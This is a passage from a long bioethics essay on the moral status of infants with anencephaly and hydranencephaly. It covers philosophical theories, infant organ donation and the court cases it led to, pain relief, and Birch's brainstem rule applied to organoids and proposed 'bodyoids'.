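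Benedict Ashley, a Dominican theologian, gives the fuller argument in *Observations on the Document* (1998). He considers whether an infant with anencephaly might never have been a person, because a genetic defect was so severe that the embryo never received a human soul. He agrees that something similar happens with a hydatidiform mole, a growth that results from a failed conception and never begins to develop normally. But an embryo with anencephaly develops normally until the neural tube should close. Ashley compares the infant to the children whose limbs failed to form because their mothers took the drug thalidomide, and who were certainly persons.

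Embryology supports Ashley's view, and it makes more sense to call the infant a disabled human than a different kind of thing. But the thalidomide in his comparison damaged limbs, which people don't need in order to think. The philosopher Thomas Bole argued, in a passage Ashley quotes, that the infant "is not, and cannot come to be, a person" because it can't develop the part of the brain needed for thought or any conscious experience. Ashley's comparison shows that the infant belongs to the human species, which Bole never denied.

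The bioethicist Walter Glannon takes a view similar to Bole's. According to Ryskamp's (2010) nursing thesis on anencephaly, Glannon thinks a person begins to exist only when a fetus acquires the capacity for consciousness, late in pregnancy. An infant with anencephaly would never reach that point. By the same reasoning, neither would a child with hydranencephaly whose hemispheres died early, unless the brainstem can support consciousness. Bole's and Glannon's conclusions therefore depend on the neuroscience, unlike Ashley's.

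Ashley also argues that the infant is not already dead, because death requires the whole brain to have stopped working and an infant with anencephaly may still have a working brainstem. But he justifies this standard by saying that without a brain a human being can't think, choose or act voluntarily, and it is doubtful that an infant without a cortex can do any of these things either. He compares the infant to a patient in a vegetative state, and says we must treat someone as alive unless we are certain they are dead.

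This principle of caution is sensible when people are unsure of the facts. But Ashley and Bole could agree about every fact of an infant's brain and still disagree about whether the infant is a person, and it is less clear that caution settles a philosophical dispute. The burden of caution also falls mostly on the mother. Ashley accepts that carrying the pregnancy to term can be agonising for her, but thinks only a threat to her life justifies delivering the child early.

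Full moral status does not entitle the infant to every available treatment. In Ashley's view, a treatment is obligatory only if it gives the patient at least the possibility of "spiritual acts". Parents may therefore refuse treatment that would only prolong an infant's dying, but they may not hasten death. They should also keep the child comfortable and show affection. He thinks the infant probably has at most a dreamlike consciousness, which he considers relevant to pain and care but not to moral status.

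He does not discuss hydranencephaly, and his rule about treatment gives odd results there. A child with the condition who enjoys music and her mother's voice may never perform anything he would call a spiritual act. Applied literally, the rule would make it optional to fit a shunt that gave her years of such enjoyment. Even someone who shares his view of her status should probably count the enjoyment as a benefit.

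### Being someone's child

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the idea that moral status depends on what a mind can do, and she thinks about humanity differently from Lee and George. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (Häyry 2016) describes her account as starting from the fact that everyone is "some mother's child". People are born dependent on others and become part of relationships whose meaning comes from social practices such as parenthood. Those practices call for parents to care for the child for the child's own sake.

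Kittay distinguishes an infant with anencephaly from a teratoma, a tumour that can contain human tissue. A woman who believes she is pregnant but turns out to have a teratoma does not mourn the tumour as she would a child. Parents do mourn an infant with anencephaly, and Kittay thinks they are right to, because the infant could have been healthy if things had gone differently, while the tumour could never have become anyone.

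DeGrazia and Millum object that a child whom nobody loved would lose this status. But according to Ryskamp, Kittay says that a social relation does not have to involve an ongoing bond between conscious individuals. Being a child is a social role, and practices define what others owe to whoever occupies it. A foundling is still someone's child, and parents who abandon an infant fail in a duty that the role gives them. On this reading, the infant matters as much as any other, whether or not anyone cares about it.

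I would not want to overstate how much this settles.

The answer bases moral status on social practices instead of actual relationships, and practices differ. Some societies have customarily abandoned disabled newborns. Kittay would want to call that custom wrong, but she would need a reason that does not come from custom.

Pets raise a related problem. Häyry points out that people treat some animals as members of the family, nurse them when they are sick and grieve when they die. Kittay does not think this gives a dog full moral status, because she sees humanity itself as a family. Häyry concludes that her theory rests mainly on the conviction that every human belongs and no animal does, and that her account of relationships is made to fit this conviction.

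McMahan accepts that relationships can create duties, but only for the people in them. A father has a reason to care for his daughter that a stranger lacks. If shared humanity were a relationship of this sort, it would give other humans a reason to protect an infant with anencephaly, but it would give a visiting Martian no such reason. The Martian would have to respect the parents' attachment, much as we respect someone's attachment to a pet. Full moral status is supposed to create duties for everyone, so on McMahan's view a special relationship can't provide it.

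Some philosophers combine relationships with other grounds. Mary Anne Warren thinks that rights rest partly on social relationships and provide a minimum of protection where caring relationships have broken down. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* argues that some humans with profound disabilities may not be persons but still deserve equal consideration, because they have a special relation to persons.

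### Duties without moral status

Someone who thinks an infant with anencephaly has no moral status can still think it wrong to treat the infant as an object. The most obvious reason is harm to the parents, but that reason would not count against a painless experiment on the child if the parents had agreed to it.

Respect for human remains depends less directly on the parents' wishes. Most people think it wrong to mistreat a corpse, even though it feels nothing. This respect is usually for the person who died, which is hard to say of an infant who, on this view, was never a person. A closer comparison is a stillborn baby, whom parents may name and bury. But respect for the dead allows an autopsy if the family consents, so it protects an infant much less than full moral status would.

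The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other reasons, which concern the effects on everyone else. People using a test of mental capacity might set the bar too high and exclude others who do have full moral status. People who get used to treating some humans as things may become callous towards the rest. And anyone might one day suffer brain damage and need protection themselves.

These predictions about behaviour could be wrong. Doctors have treated brain death as death for decades without any obvious loss of concern for living patients who are unconscious. McMahan also thinks that favouring our own species encourages people to disregard animals, and that this harms far more animals than it benefits disabled humans. But the worry about disabled people deserves some weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that disability scholars object even to philosophers'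 hypothetical cases, because readers will apply them to real people.

Contractualists think morality consists of rules people could reasonably agree to. Some argue that these rules would protect the child, because a parent could reasonably refuse any agreement that left their child unprotected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether this protection would be for the child's own sake.

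### What proof of consciousness would change

The middle columns of the table give each theory's verdict on a child who feels nothing. The last column shows whether the verdict would change if researchers found that the child was conscious.

| Theory and basis of status | Anencephaly | Hydranencephaly | Would proof of consciousness change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrazia and Millum: sentience | No moral status | No moral status | Yes for both, if some experiences feel good or bad |
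| Tooley: a sense of oneself over time | No right to life | No right to life | No, though causing pain could be wrong |
| McMahan: ties to one's own future | No moral status | No moral status | Yes. Suffering would count in both, and memories and desires would give a child with hydranencephaly some status |
| Andersson: agency and potential | No rights on this basis | Some rights, if the child has rudimentary agency | Not by itself, but it would strengthen the case that a child with hydranencephaly has desires |
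| Lee and George: rational nature | Full moral status | Full moral status | No, though it would support the claim that an infant with anencephaly is a living human being |
| National Conference of Catholic Bishops and Ashley: human dignity | Full moral status | Full moral status | No, but it would affect pain relief and care |
| Kittay: being someone's child | Full moral status | Full moral status | No |
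| Duties to other people only | No moral status | No moral status | Yes, if the reason for denying status was that the child feels nothing |

Proof that these children are conscious would bring the theories closer to agreement on hydranencephaly than on anencephaly. If a child with hydranencephaly enjoys her life, nearly every theory in the table, with Tooley's as the main exception, gives some reason to help her keep living for her own sake. If an infant with anencephaly were conscious, DeGrazia and Millum would still weigh her remaining hours against other people's interests, while Lee and George would forbid anyone to shorten her life.

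## Organ donation, life support and the courts

Doctors and judges have had to make decisions about anencephaly even though philosophers disagree about it. The hardest arose from the shortage of organs for babies. An infant with anencephaly will almost certainly die soon but often has a healthy heart, liver and kidneys, and some parents want to donate those organs to save another child.

### The dead donor rule

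Under the dead donor rule, transplant surgeons may not remove an organ that someone needs to live until that person is dead. A living adult can donate one kidney, but not a heart. The rule protects donors and reassures everyone else that signing a donor card won't get them killed.

How much the rule forbids depends on what counts as death. American doctors used to declare death when breathing and heartbeat stopped for good. Ventilators complicated this, because a machine can keep blood moving through a body whose brain has stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors could declare death in such cases, and in 1981 a presidential commission endorsed a similar standard. Under the model law that followed, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead when either of these has irreversibly stopped:

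1. circulation and breathing
2. all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem

Doctors call the second condition whole-brain death. A breathing infant with anencephaly meets neither condition, because its heart is beating and at least part of its brainstem works.

Whole-brain death is also hard to confirm in these infants. Malta's Bioethics Consultative Committee, in *Organ Donation from Anencephalic Infants* (2009), explains that American guidelines from 1987 gave no criteria for babies under seven days old, and most infants with anencephaly don't live that long. Two of the usual supporting tests, an EEG and a scan of blood flow in the brain, may not help when the hemispheres are missing.

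In 1976 the philosopher Robert Veatch proposed a different definition of death, in which a person dies on permanently losing consciousness, even if the brainstem still drives breathing. Churchill and Pinkus (1990), in *The Use of Anencephalic Organs*, trace how able defenders took up this "higher-brain" definition but failed to persuade the 1981 commission. It would have made donation from infants with anencephaly much easier, but it would also have made a declaration of death depend on a theory of consciousness. A doctor who accepted the definition and thought that consciousness needs a cortex would have to call a laughing five-year-old with hydranencephaly dead if scans showed no working cortex.

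### The first transplants

In May 1966 the surgeon Adrian Kantrowitz was ready to try a heart transplant on a newborn in New York whose heart defects nobody could repair. His team had practised with more than 400 transplants in dogs, mostly puppies. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Replacing Hearts*, his hospital's chief of obstetrics wrote to 500 hospitals looking for an infant with anencephaly to be the donor. They found one in Oregon and flew the baby to New York. The surgeons had to wait until the donor's heart stopped, and by then it was too weak to use. The intended recipient died several weeks later.

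Kantrowitz tried again on 6 December 1967, three days after Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, in Cape Town. As before, he had to wait for the donor's heart to stop. The transplanted heart took over the recipient's circulation but failed within seven hours.

The doctors involved seem to have worried little about ethics. Churchill and Pinkus quote a 1969 transplant report that described "a minimum of legal, moral or ethical obstacles" to using these infants. Other researchers examined the hearts of 79 infants who had died with anencephaly to see whether the hearts were suitable for transplant. Interest faded after a few years mainly because surgeons couldn't stop recipients' bodies from rejecting the organs.

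Better anti-rejection drugs revived the idea in the 1980s. In West Germany, Holzgreve published a paper on kidney transplants from infants with anencephaly whose doctors had not tested them for brain death. According to the Bioethics Consultative Committee, the justification was that the infants had never been alive, even though their hearts were beating. This is plainly wrong in the ordinary sense of "alive", which covers an infant who breathes, sucks and moves. It makes more sense as a claim that the infants had never been persons, but that claim needs an argument like Thomas Bole's.

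A task force of American medical societies found only 12 successful transplants from infants with anencephaly by 1990. Surgeons had the best results when they put the infant on life support immediately and took the organs as soon as possible, whether or not the brainstem was working. But only four transplants were done this way, so the evidence for the method was weak.

### Baby Gabrielle and Loma Linda

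Karen and Fred Schouten, a couple from Ontario, learned early in the pregnancy that their first child had anencephaly. They decided against an abortion in the hope that her organs could help another baby, the Los Angeles Times reported in *'Baby Paul's' New Heart Came From Canada Child*. Gabrielle was born on 12 October 1987. Doctors in Ontario declared her clinically dead and then restarted her respirator to protect her organs, according to City News Group, a local California publisher. After they established brain death, a team flew her to Loma Linda University Medical Center in California. On 16 October the surgeon Leonard Bailey transplanted her heart into three-hour-old Paul Holc.

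Gabrielle's doctors had followed the dead donor rule, though the American guidelines had no criteria for diagnosing death at her age. Paul was reportedly still alive at 37.

Other parents asked Loma Linda to accept their babies, and in December 1987 the hospital set up a formal programme. Doctors would put an infant with anencephaly on a respirator for up to seven days and test for brain death. If the brainstem was still working after a week, they would remove the respirator and let the infant die. The fifth infant, Baby Cassandra, reached the seven-day limit in March 1988. *The State* (1988), a news item in the Los Angeles Times, reported that she was still breathing on her own after doctors removed the respirator.

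Loma Linda suspended the programme in the summer of 1988. The published results cover 12 infants, six of whom had intensive care from birth and six later. Only two met the criteria for brain death within the week, and surgeons transplanted no organs from either. According to the Associated Press article *Infant Organ Donation Still a Medical, Moral Quandary*, one infant's organs were no longer usable, and there was no suitable recipient for the other's.

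Joyce Peabody, the head of neonatology, explained the problem at a press conference covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Harvesting of Baby Organs Not Feasible*. Intensive care from birth kept the heart and liver healthy, but it also kept the brainstem working, so the infant did not die as soon as usual. If doctors waited to start intensive care until death was near, a lack of oxygen might already have damaged the organs. Even then, reviving the heart and liver could revive the brainstem. The programme had cost about $250,000, and Peabody said the staff had found it hard to watch the babies die.

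Two of the next three infants that the hospital in Ontario kept on respirators also did not become brain dead within a week. The third may have been the five-day-old girl whose liver went to a recipient in the United States who then needed another transplant. The Associated Press reported in 1989 that doctors worldwide had accepted 80 infants with anencephaly as possible donors since the 1960s, and that 41 had become donors. Eleven kidney transplants and one heart transplant, Paul's, had succeeded.

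These results are good evidence that surgeons could rarely get usable organs while following the dead donor rule. They are less useful for judging whether the rule was right for these infants. Someone who thought the infants had no interests could conclude that doctors should stop waiting for brain death. Loma Linda also gave supporters of the rule a reason for caution, because some doctors had referred infants without anencephaly to the programme.

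### Baby Theresa

In 1992 two parents in Florida asked a court to declare their newborn daughter Theresa dead so that they could donate her organs. They had learned in about the eighth month of pregnancy that she had anencephaly, and her mother had a caesarean section in the hope that it would do less damage to the organs. The hospital's staff had refused to declare her dead because they feared prosecution or a lawsuit.

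The trial judge, Estella Moriarty, also refused, ruling that Florida law did not allow a declaration of death while the brainstem worked. "Death is fact, not an opinion," she said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When the State Makes a Family Tragedy Worse*. Theresa died after a few days, but the state's highest court took the case anyway because the same question was likely to come up again.

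The Supreme Court of Florida held in *In re T.A.C.P.* (1992) that anencephaly alone does not make a newborn legally dead for the purposes of organ donation. The justices thought Moriarty had used the wrong law, because Florida's brain-death statute covered only people whose breathing and circulation depended on machines, and Theresa was breathing by herself at the time of the hearing. They adopted the traditional test, based on heartbeat and breathing, as part of Florida's common law. Theresa's heart was beating and she was breathing, so she was alive, and taking her organs would have been illegal.

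The justices declined to create a special rule for anencephaly because they found no consensus about how useful the organs were, about the ethics, or about the legal consequences. A 1988 Florida bill that would have counted anencephaly as death never got out of committee. The justices also rejected the argument that the parents' right to privacy covered the decision, since that right doesn't let parents donate the organs of a living child.

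Consciousness played almost no part in the Supreme Court of Florida's decision. The court accepted the medical task force's view that infants with anencephaly are permanently unconscious because they lack a cortex, but added that nobody had established beyond all doubt that they can't suffer. The parties disagreed about whether Theresa could feel pain, and the justices called that dispute moot because she was alive under Florida law either way.

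Some of the parties had described children several years old, with intact skulls, as having anencephaly. The justices replied that these children had other conditions and that the ruling did not apply to them. They did not name hydranencephaly, but the description fits it.

The justices did not say who was right on the ethical questions or decide whether Theresa was a person in the moral sense. They considered the argument that treating these infants as dead would amount to calling them "nonpersons" and could endanger other people who lack cognition, but they took no side on it. Because they left the question open, parents who wanted to donate had to wait until the organs were probably useless.

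### The American Medical Association changes its mind twice

In 1988 the American Medical Association (AMA) opposed taking organs from infants with anencephaly before death. Its ethics council reversed this position in June 1994, and the AMA's journal published the council's full report in May 1995. *Anencephalic Newborns as Organ Donors* (2022) reprints the report with the AMA's current rule.

The argument for the change rested on consciousness:

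1. The dead donor rule protects people's interest in staying alive.
2. A being that has never been conscious and never will be has no interests.
3. Infants with anencephaly have never been conscious and never will be.
4. So the rule does not protect anything that belongs to these infants.

The council required that two specialists from outside the transplant team confirm the diagnosis, and that the parents raise the subject themselves and give their wishes in writing. The law would have had to change before any surgeon could act on the opinion.

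Step 2 is close to DeGrazia and Millum's view that only beings who can feel have interests. Anyone who bases moral status on being human would reject step 2 and consider step 3 irrelevant. But many people who accept step 2 should have hesitated over step 3. The council acknowledged that these infants may cry, pull away from something painful and make the same faces as healthy babies. It said that, because they lack working hemispheres, this behavior only looked like consciousness. That reasoning treats the cortical theory as an established fact.

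Step 3 also supported the council's answer to the fear that doctors would go on to take organs from other patients. The council argued that infants with anencephaly are unique because they have never been conscious and never could be, whereas infants with other severe disabilities are conscious to some degree. This is hard to reconcile with a report the council cited, in which the Multi-Society Task Force included hydranencephaly in the vegetative state. A child who was vegetative from birth would never have been conscious either. So either anencephaly was not unique, or the task force was wrong about hydranencephaly and a missing cortex was a poor reason for certainty about anencephaly. The council could have pointed to the damaged brainstem in anencephaly as a difference, but it didn't.

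Critics also thought that few children would benefit. Alan Shewmon, who later examined the four children with hydranencephaly at home, estimated with colleagues in 1989 that about 20 infants a year would survive long-term with a donated heart or liver, and another 25 would benefit from a kidney. The council thought the estimate was too low, and added that saving even 20 lives is significant. That seems right if the infants who supply the organs lose nothing, but the number of lives saved isn't evidence of that.

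Parents, doctors, religious groups and specialist medical societies quickly objected to the opinion, according to *Considering Organ Donation by Anencephalic Neonates* (Lagay, 2004). It also conflicted with the policy of the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the national transplant system and requires a declaration of death before donation. In December 1995 the AMA withdrew the opinion and went back to its earlier rule.

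The council gave two reasons, doubts about the accuracy of diagnosis and incomplete understanding of how conscious these newborns might be. It called on scientists to study the question to guide future policy. Lagay thinks the main lesson was about public values, because society was not ready to let anyone else end such a life. Good evidence that the infants feel nothing would be a reason to bring back the 1994 opinion if the real obstacle was uncertainty about consciousness, but it would make no difference if the obstacle was the belief that nobody may kill a living infant.

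Research has not settled whether these newborns can be conscious, and few people seem to have tried to find out. The AMA nevertheless writes in its current code that they "are thought to be unique" because they lack past consciousness and have no potential for future consciousness. This wording is more cautious than the 1994 version. The rule no longer depends on the claim, since doctors may take organs only after declaring death by accepted medical standards.

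But the code also lets doctors ventilate an infant to keep the organs healthy until then. Consciousness still matters here, because an infant who can feel discomfort may go through a week of it for another child's sake, while one who feels nothing is not harmed. Malta's Bioethics Consultative Committee takes the stricter view that doctors should ventilate these infants only in the infants' own interest.

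The public may be more open to donation before death than the protests suggested. The essayist Gwern's *Anencephaly Infant Organ Donation Survey* asked 300 Americans in November 2025 whether surgeons could ethically end an anencephalic infant's life by taking its organs, if the parents agreed and the organs would save another child. Forty per cent said yes, 48% said only after natural death, and 7% said no. The survey was small, and participants took less than a minute on average to answer. Its description also referred to "brainless bodies", which leaves out the brainstem and the question of whether the infant feels anything. Far fewer participants accepted deliberately creating such bodies for their organs.

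### Baby K

Baby K was born with anencephaly in Virginia in October 1992 and had trouble breathing. Doctors put her on a ventilator to confirm the diagnosis and give her mother time to understand it. They then recommended giving her only warmth, food and water. Her mother wanted her kept alive and refused, out of what an earlier court opinion, quoted in the Roanoke Times, called a "firm Christian faith that all life should be protected".

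The hospital tried to transfer the baby, but every nearby hospital with a children's intensive care unit turned her down. She moved to a nursing home in November and returned to the hospital three times with breathing difficulties. After the second visit, the hospital asked a federal court to declare that it did not have to ventilate her. The baby's father and her court-appointed guardian supported the hospital.

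The case depended on the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act, which Congress had passed to stop hospitals from turning away patients who couldn't pay. A hospital with an emergency department must examine anyone who comes to it for treatment. If it finds an emergency, it must stabilise the patient or arrange a proper transfer.

In the Fourth Circuit's *In the Matter of Baby "K"* (1994), two of the three appeal judges ruled for the mother. The hospital argued that it gave every infant with anencephaly the same basic care, and that anencephaly was the relevant condition. The majority answered that the emergency was the failure to breathe, and that the hospital would ventilate any other baby who stopped breathing. The hospital also argued that ventilation exceeded the normal standard of care, and that Virginia law let doctors refuse treatment they thought inappropriate. The majority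 found no exception on either ground in the federal law, which overrides conflicting state law.

The third judge, Sprouse, thought Congress had never meant the law to cover such a case. He argued that Baby K's breathing crises were part of one fatal condition and that courts should not treat each as a separate emergency. His reading of what Congress intended is reasonable, though the majority's reading is closer to the text of the law.

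All three Fourth Circuit judges accepted that Baby K was permanently unconscious and couldn't see or hear. The majority still required the hospital to treat her, because the law protects "any individual" with an emergency condition, conscious or not. The court said it was not its role to decide whether the treatment was morally or ethically proper. The lower court had also found that refusing ventilation because of anencephaly would break two disability discrimination laws, but the appeal judges did not need to rule on that.

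The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Baby K died of cardiac arrest at two and a half, on her sixth visit to the emergency department. Her survival shows that these infants usually live only a few hours or days partly because they receive so little treatment. *Prolonged Survival of two Anencephalic Infants* (1993) describes two others who lived for 7 and 10 months without prolonged ventilation. One of them met all four of the medical task force's criteria for anencephaly.

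The judges simply accepted that Baby K was unconscious, so their ruling is not evidence that she was. Nobody appears to have published careful tests of her responses. This was a missed opportunity, because she lived far longer than the newborns in the earlier experiments.

### Brazil's ruling on pregnancy

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court said more about personhood in an abortion case. Brazilian criminal law allowed abortion only after rape or to save the woman's life. In 2004 a national confederation of health workers asked the court to rule that ending a pregnancy in which the fetus had anencephaly was not a crime. The judges agreed in April 2012, by eight votes to two.

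Marco Aurélio Mello, the lead judge, argued that a fetus with anencephaly would never become a person. He also thought that forcing a woman to carry the pregnancy to term violated her dignity, health and freedom. One of the two dissenters, Ricardo Lewandowski, thought only Congress could create a new exception. The other, Cezar Peluso, thought the fetus was a living human being whom the law should protect. His view was much closer to that of the American bishops, who reject anencephaly as a reason even for early delivery.

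Mello's argument about personhood resembles Bole's, but the ruling did not require everyone to accept it. A woman might be entitled to end the pregnancy even if the fetus had some moral status, because continuing it uses her body and may harm her health. That reason no longer applies after birth, so the ruling does not imply that a surgeon may take the heart of a breathing newborn. The ruling also offers little guidance on hydranencephaly, because the argument relied heavily on death being certain and early in anencephaly, and a child with hydranencephaly may live for decades.

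## Pain relief, organoids and human bodies grown without a cortex

The judges in the Baby Theresa and Baby K cases could rule without deciding whether either infant felt anything, but a surgeon operating on a child with hydranencephaly has to choose a dose of painkiller, and so has to act as if the child feels pain or as if she doesn't. Merker learned from the families he knew that medical staff are sometimes surprised when parents ask for pain relief before an invasive procedure, presumably because the staff assume that a child without a cortex can't feel pain.

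### Pain relief

Doctors once made a similar assumption about babies with healthy brains. Into the 1980s, many newborns, especially premature ones, had major operations with a drug to stop them moving and little or nothing for pain. Many doctors thought newborns' nervous systems were too immature for them to feel much, and worried, with some reason, that strong anaesthetics could kill a fragile baby. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a trial of 16 premature babies having an operation on a blood vessel near the heart. All received the usual light anaesthetic, and half also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl released more stress hormones and had more complications afterwards.

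Anand's trial did not measure what the babies felt, which makes it more useful for hydranencephaly. The hypothalamus and brainstem drive the hormonal response to surgery, and both usually survive in children with this condition, so pain relief might help them recover better even if they feel nothing. This is only a plausible guess, because no trial seems to have tested it in children without a cortex.

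Pain relief has costs too. Opioids slow breathing, which is a real danger for a severely disabled child with weak lungs. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on *p*, the chance that the child can feel pain, on *H*, how bad the untreated pain would be, and on *C*, the expected harm from the drug. Leaving aside any benefit to recovery, pain relief is worth giving if:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the pain of an operation would be 50 times as bad as the expected harm from the drug, a 2% chance that the child can feel pain is enough to justify giving it. The number 50 is invented, but withholding pain relief for surgery would make sense only if the doctor were nearly certain that the child feels nothing. The choice is closer when the pain is slight and the drug is risky, as with heavy sedation for a blood test, where a numbing cream would be better.

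These children also have pain outside the operating theatre, and they can't say where it hurts. Nearly all the caregivers in Aleman and Merker's survey said their child felt pain, and most recognised it by crying. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, notes that UK clinicians are already advised to assume that outward signs of pain or distress are real in patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, although much of the behaviour may be involuntary. The same advice seems right for a child with hydranencephaly. It helps less when a child's cerebral palsy is so severe that she can hardly move her face. Her doctors would do better to treat conditions that usually hurt, such as a broken bone, without waiting for her to cry.

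The case for pain relief is weaker for infants with anencephaly, because many have few working neurons in the midbrain. But they usually live for such a short time that long-term side effects don't matter. The main drawback is that a strong sedative may shorten an infant's life or make her less responsive during the only hours her parents have with her. A small dose, given when the infant seems distressed, avoids most of this harm.

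### The brainstem rule

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, studies how to treat beings that may be sentient. His 2024 paper is about brain organoids, small pieces of organised neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. An organoid can't cry or pull away, so nobody can judge from its behaviour whether it is sentient.

Birch lists five positions on consciousness that he thinks the evidence leaves open. He doesn't try to work out which theory is correct, and argues that scientists who disagree about that could still agree on the list. The right-hand column applies each position to a child with a working upper brainstem and no working cortex.

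| What a brain needs in order to feel | Could the child feel? |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms that only primates have, for example in the prefrontal cortex | No |
| The neocortex, which only mammals have | No |
| The neocortex in mammals, or a structure that does the same job in other animals, such as birds | No |
| Midbrain mechanisms that combine information, in vertebrates only | Yes |
| The same midbrain mechanisms, or a structure that does a similar job, as in insects | Yes |

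He leaves out views that he thinks have too little evidence. These include the view that a spinal cord can feel without a brainstem and the view that feeling requires language. People who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced, which is evidence against the language view. He also leaves out the full version of integrated information theory, which implies that even a lab-grown kidney has some form of consciousness.

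Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to identify what might harm the system and to design precautions. He thinks it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause a sentience candidate to suffer without first considering which precautions would be proportionate.

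The brainstem rule applies this idea to organoids. An organoid is a sentience candidate if it develops or is connected to a functioning brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. A device that did the same job in place of the brainstem would also count. Birch leaves open that organoids could qualify in other ways.

Merker's supporters have reason to accept the rule, because on his theory such an organoid would probably be sentient. People who think feeling depends on the cortex usually compare the brainstem to a computer's power cable, which the computer needs but which runs no programs. They would expect a brainstem without a cortex to feel nothing, but they can still accept the rule, because it only requires them to admit that Merker might be right.

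Birch reports that LeDoux, a cortical theorist, now thinks only the more demanding kinds of consciousness require the most distinctively primate parts of the prefrontal cortex, and that a simpler kind may exist in many more animals. If so, LeDoux's theory gives less reason than it once did to be sure that a child with hydranencephaly feels nothing.

A theorist who puts the chance that Merker is right at one in a million could still reject the rule. Birch admits that deciding which possibilities are realistic involves a value judgement as well as science. But so low a chance is hard to justify here. As the example with *q* showed, even someone who thinks unconscious circuits explain the children's behaviour very well should keep the confidence they started with. They would need other, very strong evidence to be almost certain that a brainstem can't feel, and the experiments on healthy adults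 don't provide it.

### Organoids, and mice without much of their cortex

Birch thinks that organoids, as they stood when he wrote in 2024, were not sentience candidates, because most are clusters of cortical neurons with no brainstem. This makes them roughly the opposite of a child with hydranencephaly. Size doesn't rule them out, since some are about as large as the brain of a bee, which has about a million neurons and may be sentient. Merker's theory gives no reason to worry about them. Cortical theories give somewhat more, but the tissue still lacks the brainstem input that activates a normal cortex.

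Birch was alarmed by an experiment in which Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months. The organoids produced bursts of synchronised activity. A computer model trained to estimate premature babies' ages from their EEGs could also estimate the organoids' ages, with moderate accuracy. This doesn't show that the organoids were like babies' brains, because the model looked only for similarities. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that an international team has since kept some organoids alive for five years. Other researchers have placed organoids next to a mouse's spinal cord and seen them make the mouse's muscle contract. Birch imagines someone connecting an organoid to a whole mouse brainstem, and thinks consistency would then require us to treat it as a sentience candidate, as we do people with hydranencephaly.

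If researchers make organoids that meet the rule, Birch proposes either banning that type of organoid or requiring an ethical review like the one for animal experiments. He also warns that a ban on all brain organoids might cause more suffering than it prevents, because organoids could replace some experiments on mice, and almost everyone agrees that mice can suffer.

*When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) discusses a recent experiment that put human cortical organoids into mice with something close to hydranencephaly. In the *Nature* study, Kaganovsky and colleagues genetically modified mice so that much of the cortex and hippocampus never developed, which left them with about half the normal amount of brain tissue. Soon after birth, the researchers put four organoids into the empty space in some of these mice, and the grafts grew and connected with the mouse's nervous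 system. The modified mice, with or without grafts, pulled away from heat and touch about as much as normal mice did.

Lavazza points out that pulling away doesn't show whether the unpleasant side of pain stayed the same, and that nobody can assume the loss of cortex abolished it. A mouse might also keep the capacity to suffer but lose the usual ways of showing it. He suggests checking the animals' welfare repeatedly as the grafts mature and using stricter criteria for stopping the experiment.

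The researchers gave the mice anaesthesia and pain relief, perhaps because rules on animal experiments generally require it. But a hospital should easily be able to do the same for a child with the same kind of brain damage, and staff should not need a theory of consciousness to agree to it.

### Applying the rule to the children

A typical child with hydranencephaly clearly meets the rule, because she has a working midbrain and she sleeps and wakes. Her doctors therefore can't reasonably ignore the possibility that she is sentient, even if her scan shows no cortex, though meeting the rule doesn't show that she is. Her behaviour adds evidence that no isolated organoid could provide.

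Infants with anencephaly are harder to classify, because in many of them the midbrain doesn't seem to work. An infant who lives for an hour also has no time to show a sleep-wake cycle. Infants who don't meet the rule could still be sentient, and a doctor at the bedside can't tell which ones have a working midbrain. It therefore makes sense to treat all of them as possible candidates for sentience when the precaution is easy to take, as pain relief is.

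Under Birch's approach, more burdensome precautions need better evidence. Its main advantage over a general instruction to err on the side of caution is that it takes the burden of each precaution into account and doesn't require anyone to treat the infant as conscious for every purpose.

### The proposal to grow "bodyoids"

In March 2025, the Stanford researchers Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi proposed creating human bodies that could not be conscious, which they call "bodyoids" (*Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*). Researchers would grow them from stem cells, with genetic changes to stop the parts of the brain needed for awareness from forming. Nobody can do this yet. It would require an artificial womb or a woman willing to carry the pregnancy.

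They see several benefits. Bodyoids could supply organs for transplant, and an organ grown from a patient's own cells should be a very good match. Companies could test drugs on a human bodyoid before giving them to volunteers, which should work better than testing on mice. Animal bodyoids could provide meat and replace laboratory animals that can suffer. The researchers recommend starting with animals and call the ethical concerns about human bodyoids substantial.

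The argument for bodyoids is strongest as a comparison with current practice. Medicine already uses millions of animals that almost certainly feel pain, and patients die while waiting for organs. If a bodyoid really felt nothing, someone who thinks only feeling matters would find it hard to prefer the present system.

The idea of growing human bodies without a cortex predates the term for them. Gwern's *‘anencephaly’ directory* lists Charles Krauthammer's "Of Headless Mice… And Men" from 1998 and a 2017 paper by Stirton and Lawrence with the subtitle "The Case for Farming Organs in Brainless Humans".

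### R3 Bio

In March 2026 R3 Bio, a start-up based in Richmond, California, told Wired that it had raised money to create monkey "organ sacks" without sentience, as an alternative to animal testing. On 30 March, Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" as backup human bodies. Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* describes the ultimate idea as transplanting an ageing or ill person's brain into the clone.

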